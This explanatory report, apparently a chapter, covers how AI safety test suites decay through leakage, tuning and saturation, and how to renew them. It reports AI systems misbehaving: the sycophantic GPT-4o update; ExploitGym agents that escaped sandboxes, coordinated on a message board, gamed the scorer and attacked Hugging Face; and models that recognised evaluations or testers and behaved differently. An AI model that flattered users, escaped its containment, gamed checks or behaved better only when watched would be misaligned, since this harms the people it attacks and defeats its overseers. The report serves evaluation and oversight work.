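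Answers can also leak through the test environment. In one test, OpenAI had models choose which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one was correct. Some versions of the model worked this out during development because a setting in the computing environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI discovered the leak by analysing transcripts, and the leak contributed to the decision to retire the test. Astra's final score on the test was 0%, so the score alone gave no reason to suspect a leak.

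Keeping questions off the web reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an outside evaluator who sends them to a model through the developer's servers also gives them to the developer. The evaluator needs an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them.

### When developers train towards the score

A test can lose value even if nobody trains on its questions. Suppose a team trains several versions of a model, runs the same test on each, keeps the best version and starts again from there. Some of the improvement will be real, and some will come from choosing versions that happen to suit those questions. If the score on the familiar test keeps rising while scores on unused questions of the same kind lag further behind, the team has probably been tuning to the test.

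A developer who sees only total scores, and never the answer key, can still raise a score on a test without building a better model. In an extreme example, the developer tosses a coin to produce 101 sets of answers to a test of 400 yes-or-no questions. By chance, a typical set scores about two percentage points above or below 50%. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that each set is now slightly better than chance on this test, and then answers each question by majority vote among the 101 sets. The combined answers will get about 66% of these questions right, but only 50% of any new ones.

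Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about public leaderboards for machine-learning competitions. With n questions and k submissions, the error in the reported score can grow roughly as √(k/n) if competitors can use earlier scores to choose later submissions, but only as √((log k)/n) if they fix all their submissions in advance. Blum and Hardt proposed publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the previous best, so that competitors learn nothing from small random differences.

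The same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in *The reusable holdout*. Analysts work on one set of data, and a program checks their findings against a second, hidden set. If the results on the two sets roughly agree, the program returns the result from the first set, so the analysts learn almost nothing new about the hidden one. If the results disagree, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. In a simulation with random labels, where no method could be right more than half the time, ordinary reuse of the hidden data made a method appear about 63% accurate. With the new procedure, its apparent accuracy stayed near 50%.

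These results show what can happen in bad cases, but image recognition fared better in practice. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test that researchers had reused for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and models with higher scores on the old images kept their full advantage. If researchers had mainly been tuning to the old test, the newest models should have lost some of their lead.

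Some of the drop occurred because the new images were harder, although Recht's team had tried to match the difficulty of the originals. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had selected the images. Evaluators who write new questions therefore can't assume that a lower score means the old test had leaked.

The reassuring part of the ImageNet result applies less well to current AI models. The image classifiers did not train on the test images, so the study is weak evidence about leakage. Modern developers can also try many more versions and choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores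 vary independently, picking the highest score will overstate their true level by about two standard errors on average. On a 400-question test with a true pass rate of 90%, that is three percentage points. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' preferences, so the paper doesn't show how much developers tune to safety tests, but picking the best of many variants can inflate safety scores in the same way.

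### One company's tests over fifteen months

By August 2025, OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes, had become "relatively saturated". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that recent models performed almost perfectly on the test and that it no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. The company again published results from the standard test, alongside those from its harder Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced with an earlier product and which use realistic conversations with many turns. By September 2026, the main results no longer included the standard test, and much of the rest of the published suite had also changed.

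| Area | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Standard set and Production Benchmarks | Production Benchmarks, with further tests for users under 18 and for agents |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject | Fixed prompts written by attacking models, and attackers that adapt over several turns |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads) | Browsing, tool-calling and coding tests | Automated attacks and an outside benchmark |
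| Factual errors | Realistic prompts, LongFact, FActScore and SimpleQA | Conversations in which users had reported an error |
| Deception | Coding, broken tools, missing images and unanswerable questions | Coding and a broken search tool |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) | Own test and score | No separate section |

The Astra card also records changes to tests that OpenAI had introduced or used in other cards. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests as saturated, along with two cybersecurity tests (a set of hacking exercises and CVE-Bench). The success rate is already 99.79% on one of the replacement prompt-injection tests, and it is 99.99% on a related test of whether users can override a developer's instructions. In biology, OpenAI kept one of its three tests for the Critical threshold, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and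 replaced the other two with three tests based on unpublished experiments. For machine learning, it kept the most informative problems from an older benchmark and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026.

Further changes followed within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, has new sections called MentalHealthBench and Blocker Deception, but no section for the honeypot test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) of 26 October, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the honeypot test again and keeps the tests with challenging prompts.

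The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), keeps Blocker Deception and has separate sections for tests used to judge the company's risk thresholds and for "additional informational assessments". This makes it easier to try out a new test before any verdict depends on it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out several biology tests he had not seen before. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results would support. Unpublished results protect well against leakage, but 21 are too few to separate two models of similar ability.

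OpenAI changes its published tests often, so it clearly has not been rerunning an old suite out of habit. However, the changes prevent outside readers from following any single published measure of sycophancy, or of several kinds of factual error, from GPT-5 to Astra. OpenAI may still run the older tests privately, but readers can't tell whether a discontinued test would have shown improvement.

### Testing new models on old failures

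OpenAI built the current Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, which makes the benchmarks harder but also affects comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 2% of all conversations, and their failures are unrelated. Evaluators then test both models on 400 conversations that the old model mishandled. The old model fails on all 400 by construction, while the new one fails on about 8, so the new model appears fifty times safer even though the two are equally safe overall.

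Real differences would be smaller, because related models share many failures and the same model may answer differently the second time. The bias also disappears if the failures came from a model older than both models being compared. But OpenAI warns only that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and says its comparison scores are meant to show relative performance. Readers need to know which models supplied the failures before they can use the scores that way.

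OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts show how large the effect might be. Attacking models wrote the prompts with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI wrote that it therefore expected those models to score low. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned the patterns of familiar attackers. The bias remains, though, because this attacker was also trying to defeat earlier models. Tests with attackers that adapt to whichever model they face give a fairer comparison. Astra improved on those tests as well, so the progress is probably real even if the fixed prompts exaggerate it.

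A test set built from earlier models' failures can still reveal some new ones. The Production Benchmarks, for example, exposed the regressions on hate and sexual content in GPT-5's faster main model. But such a set is much less likely to include situations that earlier models handled well and a new one handles badly, because evaluators had no reason to add them.

An ordinary sample of past work can fill part of this gap. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, without selecting tasks for earlier failures. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. A test suite built only from GPT-5.6 Sol's worst failures might have missed that increase. Finding problems that appear in no past conversation requires a different kind of search.

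### Why tests go without maintenance

OpenAI can replace its tests because it has staff, users and a constant supply of new conversations. Public benchmarks often have none of these. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in universities and companies. The interviewers asked mainly about changes in what counts as harmful, but the developers repeatedly raised leakage, saturation and tuning as more immediate worries.

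Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He believed a question remains valid only until someone shares it, and he gave each published set an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of reward. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone used it. Another needed new data that was hard to obtain. Li and colleagues also found that the participants working in industry relied on red teaming, user logs and feedback for their own safety evaluations rather than published benchmarks.

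The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited participants largely through their own contacts. The participants worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so people who write tests for weapons or cyberattacks may behave differently. Even so, the study identifies a plausible reason why an evaluator might inherit an outdated test. The people who know its weaknesses have moved on, and there is no accepted rule for when to retire it. An evaluation team that adopts a public benchmark should assume that it must also maintain the test.

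### Renewing a test suite

A team can limit all three kinds of wear by dividing its questions into a fixed core, a fresh set for each model and a hidden reserve. It also needs a rule for retiring tests. No published study has tested this whole procedure on AI safety evaluations. The procedure combines the ideas of Dwork, Blum and Hardt with practices that appear separately in current assessments.

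The core is a fixed set of questions, scored the same way every time, that evaluators run on both the new model and a stored reference model. It shows long-term trends and can also alert evaluators to a problem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes repeating a benchmark that asks for help evading DNA order screening. Earlier models had refused such requests even with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A team that had retired the benchmark because models always refused would have missed the change, so saturated safety tests are worth keeping if they take little effort to run.

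For each new model, someone also writes fresh questions to the same written specification. The team gives the core and fresh questions to both the old and new models. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Core questions passed | Fresh questions passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| New model | 92% | 78% | 14 points |

The fresh questions are probably a little harder, since the old model also did worse on them. The new model gained 12 points on the core questions but only 4 on the fresh ones, and the 8-point difference may reflect leakage or tuning. With 400 questions in each set, the standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points, so the team has a reason to investigate but not yet proof. It could read transcripts for signs of recall, or reword the core questions and see whether the new model's score falls. The comparison won't detect leakage that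 helped both models equally. Once the team has used the fresh questions, it can give them to the developers for training and write new ones for the next model.

The reserved questions are for deciding whether to release a model. People outside the training team, and preferably outside the company, should hold them and open only one part for each model. They tell the developers whether the model passed and which broad kind of problem they found, but not the exact score or the questions. If the developers then retrain the model, the holders should check the repair with another part, because a model that now passes the questions it failed before may have learned only to handle those questions.

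Testing each new model on an unused part of the reserve is expensive at the current pace of releases. A part with 300 questions can put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate if the model never fails. At one release every 27 days, a year's supply is roughly 4,000 questions, not counting any needed for second attempts. If each question takes an hour to write and check, that is full-time work for more than two people. Teams that can't afford this could keep the reserve for the most dangerous areas, or reuse each part a few times and record every use.

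Evaluators should agree on the retirement rule before they see the new model's results, so that nobody can drop a test because the score is unwelcome. A reasonable rule would stop counting a test as evidence of progress in any of these cases:

- The last three models all scored within the margin of error of the limit, or of one another while related tests still separated them.
- The gap between core and fresh questions widened significantly for two models in a row.
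- Evaluators found a flaw that lets a model pass without the ability or behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

Retiring a test should not overturn a conclusion that relied on it. OpenAI is considering dropping two biology tests on which Astra scored above the thresholds for High capability. That would be harmless as long as OpenAI continues to treat Astra as High. It would be a mistake to relax the safeguards later because no current test places Astra above the threshold.

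Updating a test makes its scores harder to compare across models, even when the changes look minor. In September 2026 OpenAI slightly updated several of its alignment tests and reran the older GPT-5.6 Sol on them. The share of runs in which that model tried to get round a denied request rose from 5% to 7.3%, and the share in which it attacked the honeypot rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Because OpenAI tested the old model on both versions, readers could see that these increases did not come from a new model. Changing the AI judge that grades the answers can also shift scores.

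Whenever evaluators replace a test, they should therefore run the old and new versions on at least two of the same models and publish all the results, so that they can estimate how scores on one correspond to scores on the other. The errors in these estimates accumulate with each replacement. If each conversion has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error after nine replacements is 2 × √9 = 6 points, which is larger than many differences between successive models. The fixed core doesn't have this problem, but leakage and tuning will tend to make its trend look too favourable. If the core and the fresh questions give conflicting results about whether the new model has improved, evaluators should give more weight to the fresh ones.

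## Looking for failures that the inherited tests do not cover

Fresh questions keep a test informative, but the test still covers only a known problem. A test detects a failure only if it puts the model in a situation that triggers the failure and scores the resulting behaviour as a failure. Evaluators who build a test suite from past failures know how to do both for those failures, but for a new kind of failure they may not know which situation triggers it or what behaviour to score.

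Improving the tests for old problems helps very little in finding new kinds of failure. Suppose a suite covers 60% of the serious kinds of failure in a new model and catches 95% of those it covers. It catches 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% overall. Making every test perfect would raise that to only 60%, while extending the suite to cover 80% of the kinds, at the same 95% catch rate, would raise it to 76%. Evaluators can measure how well an individual test works, but they can't calculate the suite's coverage, because it depends on failures that nobody has found.

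OpenAI has described two such misses in detail, and in both the behaviour appeared during testing. Most of the evidence comes from accounts the company wrote afterwards, though outside investigators also examined part of the second case.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also had long conversations with the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the new version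 in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The only warning came from the vibe checks, where some testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. The company had to choose between the good test results and a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

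OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy, but the people who ran them already knew about the risk. The company's staff had discussed it for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave had an entire section against sycophancy.

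The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on it.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts that users complained widely after the release. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. The GPT-5 system card that August included a sycophancy score.

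### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a vulnerability to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and one another.

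The agents could install software from a shared package server, which they also used as a message board and a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

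ExploitGym measured ability and didn't score whether the models stayed within bounds. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether an agent had obtained the flag by the intended method. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through vulnerabilities nobody had known about.

The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An evaluator comparing successive models would normally ignore these tasks, since every model scored zero on them. But METR found that agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

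There were several warnings before the attack, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
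| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
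| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected them to the intrusion the next day |

Hugging Face therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to evaluations and training runs in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also wrote a test of whether models compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks.

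OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company used hindsight about the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Staff had received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and let the run continue.

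### What explains the two misses

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and ExploitGym didn't score whether agents stayed on their assigned targets. In both cases, people noticed something wrong, but the company carried on. The warnings had no test score to support them, and decision-makers gave them too little weight.

Timing mattered more in the Hugging Face case. The trouble began during training in May, in a model that wasn't going to be released, so a check just before release would never have found it. OpenAI had tested each change to GPT-4o separately, and its early assessment was that the changes may have caused sycophancy in combination. But it also tested the combined model, so better timing alone would not have solved the problem.

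Habit is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and expected this one to be fairly subtle. The decision to let an ExploitGym run continue after its agents had begun scanning the network also suggests that staff had become used to odd behaviour. But neither account records how carefully staff looked or what they expected to find. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the technical report, objects that the report contains essentially no employee reasoning. METR couldn't supply the missing information because its work didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

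Commercial pressure may have contributed to the GPT-4o decision, since the company let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts, but OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or competitor. There was also no release deadline for the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sells no models, so a purely commercial explanation doesn't fit the incident it had while testing Mythos 5, although competition between developers may still affect how much time everyone has for testing. UK AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has since tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations.

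The best-supported explanation for both OpenAI cases is that no test covered the failure and a warning was then discounted. Late or misplaced testing made the Hugging Face case worse.

### When the model recognises the test

Models can become familiar with evaluations, partly through test material in their training data. Import AI (2025) covered research in which models identified the purpose of an evaluation far more often than chance. Their reasoning mentioned clues such as multiple-choice questions and unusually formal messages. Evaluators who reuse the same format for each new model also keep those clues.

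Test recognition has become very common in some evaluations. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a finding associated with UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have believed this or acted on it, but evaluators are left with very few runs for comparison. If the same rate held in a test of 400 runs, the model would raise the possibility in 384 of them, so a clean result would mostly reflect how it behaves when it has considered that it might be in a test. Even if none of the other 16 runs contained a failure, the true failure rate in such runs could still be as high as 17%.

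Anthropic measures something narrower. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that the judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell how to adjust the audit's other results.

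Improvement across a lineage is hard to interpret because newer models may behave better only when they recognise an evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the institute's incident. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

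A model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation. The original incident had real victims, so an evaluator who dismissed the attack as role-play would have been wrong.

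### When the model recognises the tester

Models may respond to who the user is as well as to the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The main experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can show the model the email address of the user's account.

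The average differences were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said than it was with ordinary users. It also graded other answers slightly lower and reasoned more often before responding. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so working for an AI company mattered less than being a recognised person.

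Some individuals had much larger effects. The largest overall were for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. For Askell, the confidence figure fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline harmful requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models from several companies and found that 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users.

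Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have revealed this. In the main experiments, Claude mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of an evaluation in 1.5%. An average shift of one or two points wouldn't change many safety verdicts, and the study didn't test dangerous behaviour in long tasks. But an evaluation team can check for the effect with little extra work by running a sample of its tests under both its own accounts and ordinary ones. Using invented names doesn't completely solve the problem, because some behaviour might appear only with real, important people.

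### Time to explore without a script

Evaluators can reserve part of each assessment for exploration, in which they follow up whatever seems strange instead of working through fixed questions. The GPT-4o case provides some evidence that this helps, because the vibe checks were the least structured part of the process and produced the only recorded warning before release. The case also shows that a vague feeling is easy to overrule. Testers need time to turn unease into examples that other people can examine, and someone must be able to delay the release until they have.

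Research on ordinary software suggests that exploration is useful but not inherently better than following a script. Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius reported an experiment in 2007 in which 79 students tested a program, once with prepared test cases and once by exploring. The students found similar numbers of defects both ways, but made more false reports with the prepared cases. They were looking for defects in a conventional program, so the result is weak evidence of how often exploration would find a new kind of failure in an AI model.

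The Hugging Face case suggests that exploration could start with the runs that look least interesting on a score sheet, such as attempts at tasks no model has solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they reasoned for longer, so unusually long runs deserve attention. It may help to begin a session with a broad question, such as what the model does when its task is impossible, and let testers choose their own methods.

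Results from exploration are difficult to compare across models. Anthropic researchers who searched for interesting failures gave rough frequency estimates but advised caution, because they had often tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with. Another model might fail at a similar rate in a slightly different scenario that they hadn't found. Like other tests built from old failures, scenarios found in an old model also tend to make a new one look too safe, so each new model needs its own exploration.

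### New testers and earlier versions

Testers who are new to a lineage don't know which parts of a model earlier teams considered safe, so they may test those parts. METR's investigation is indirect evidence for this. Its three investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on the agents' wanting to look up solutions. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and the company twice invited it back to address questions and gaps in the data. But the investigators were outside experts studying a known incident, so their success doesn't show that newcomers would have found the problem beforehand.

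Experience also helps testers notice changes. The GPT-4o testers sensed that the tone had changed partly because they knew how the model was supposed to behave. A newcomer might have taken the flattery for the model's normal behavior. New testers are therefore best added to the experienced team, which raises questions of staffing and access.

The evidence for testing earlier versions is stronger. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who had scored that behaviour during training could have seen the rise before the July evaluations. OpenAI now plans alignment tests throughout development, including for models it uses only internally. It also plans audits to look for kinds of failure that its existing tests don't capture.

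Outside evaluators have also begun to work earlier. UK AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research, with a suite it had expanded since its first results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, eight weeks before OpenAI's agents posted their first message. A single early check can become outdated quickly, so evaluators need to repeat it as training continues.

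An early result also can't replace a test of the finished model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity ability, while the April version that selected organisations received was much stronger. Test results depend on the surrounding software as well. OpenAI found that its production setup could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold on its new test. Evaluators who had tested the model only in that setup could easily have missed how it would behave inside the company without it.

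### Reports from users

Users find problems that evaluators miss partly because there are so many users. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000. An evaluator who reads 400 typical conversations has a 4% chance of seeing it. A trial with 100,000 conversations would contain about ten cases, but if users report only one case in a hundred, the developer has about a 10% chance of receiving any reports. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation and users reported cases at the same rate, the developer would receive about 500 reports in the first week.

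This helps explain why OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within two days of completing the release, but by then people were already using the faulty model. OpenAI said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before release. That could reveal common problems while fewer people were at risk, though OpenAI's announcement includes no evidence of how many it would catch. Volunteers may also differ from the people most likely to be harmed.

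The form of the feedback matters as much as the number of users. Ratings and usage figures made the sycophantic model look successful, while written complaints helped expose its sycophancy. Developers should therefore read a sample of what users write, including comments from users who gave a positive rating. For a model used only inside the company, the equivalent would be reports from employees and from outsiders whose systems the model has affected.

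### Who finds the problems first

A developer can track the share of serious problems that someone other than the evaluators found first. Suppose ten serious problems eventually come to light in one model, and users or other outsiders found two of them first. Six come to light in the next model, and outsiders found three of them first. The total has fallen, but the outsiders' share has risen from 20% to 50%. That is a reason to look for gaps in the test suite, although with so few problems, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about a quarter of the time.

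To calculate the share consistently, the developer must decide in advance what counts as finding a problem. Hugging Face discovered the July attack first, but people at OpenAI had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. Testers sensed a change in GPT-4o before users identified its sycophancy. The developer should record who first noticed each problem, who first recognised that it was serious, and when someone acted. If outsiders are usually the first to notice, the evaluators need to search more widely. If evaluators notice first but outsiders recognise the danger, handling warnings better will help more than adding tests.

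## Staying alert when most of the material is harmless

A strange line in a transcript is a useful warning only if somebody notices it, and most transcripts contain nothing to notice. In the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed, GPT-6 Astra received about one serious flag for every 1,600 tasks. Even if problems were far more common, appearing in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, a team that read each transcript for three minutes would spend 495 of its 500 hours on harmless material.

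Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s, mostly with volunteers who watched dials or searched pictures, and sometimes with radiologists and airport screeners. We can only infer that their findings apply to people who read transcripts.

### How detection falls over a session

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators, who were missing faint signals on long watches. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps. They pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times in each half hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided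 it.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that continuous watching is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Others think the task demands too little, so the mind wanders. A third group thinks people learn that signals are rare and begin to demand more evidence before they report one. The first explanation suggests rest as a remedy, the second suggests more varied work, and the third suggests changing what people expect to see.

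Vigilance may decline during a watch for more than one reason. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani compared how 99 young adults performed at the beginning and end of a simulated watch. By the end, the participants needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal, were worse at telling signals from other events, and had more outright lapses of attention.

Mackworth's signals vanished almost at once, so an observer could miss one in a moment of inattention. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A transcript does too. The vigilance decrement therefore applies most directly to people who watch alerts during a live test.

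### Why people miss a larger share of rare problems

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this "prevalence effect" in *Nature* in 2005. Their volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the 30% rate, a team reading 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them bad, would miss 30 of the bad ones, compared with 7 at the lower rate.

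Some of these misses are mistakes in responding. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults search for tools in 1,400 displays, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 31% of the rarest tools, while those with it missed 10% and used it almost entirely to correct misses. They had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

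Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. If hasty key presses fully explained the effect, it should disappear in radiology. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the group of 14 had missed 30% in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists.

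| Searchers | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, 2005 | 7% | 30% (targets in 1% of cases) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections | 4% | 10% (2%) |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

The hospital study is the closest of these to an evaluator's job, because professionals did their ordinary work without knowing which cases were tests. Its weakness is that the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. The radiologists also knew that nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory session, although if anything that should have made them less careful there.

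Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people demand more proof before reporting one but remain just as able to tell targets from non-targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

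The hospital results fit this pattern only loosely. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Their d′ works out to about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, a difference that chance could easily produce with only 50 cancers. If the difference is real, the stricter criterion explains less than half of the extra misses, because radiologists with a d′ of 1.8 and the clinic's false-alarm rate would have missed about 17% of the cancers.

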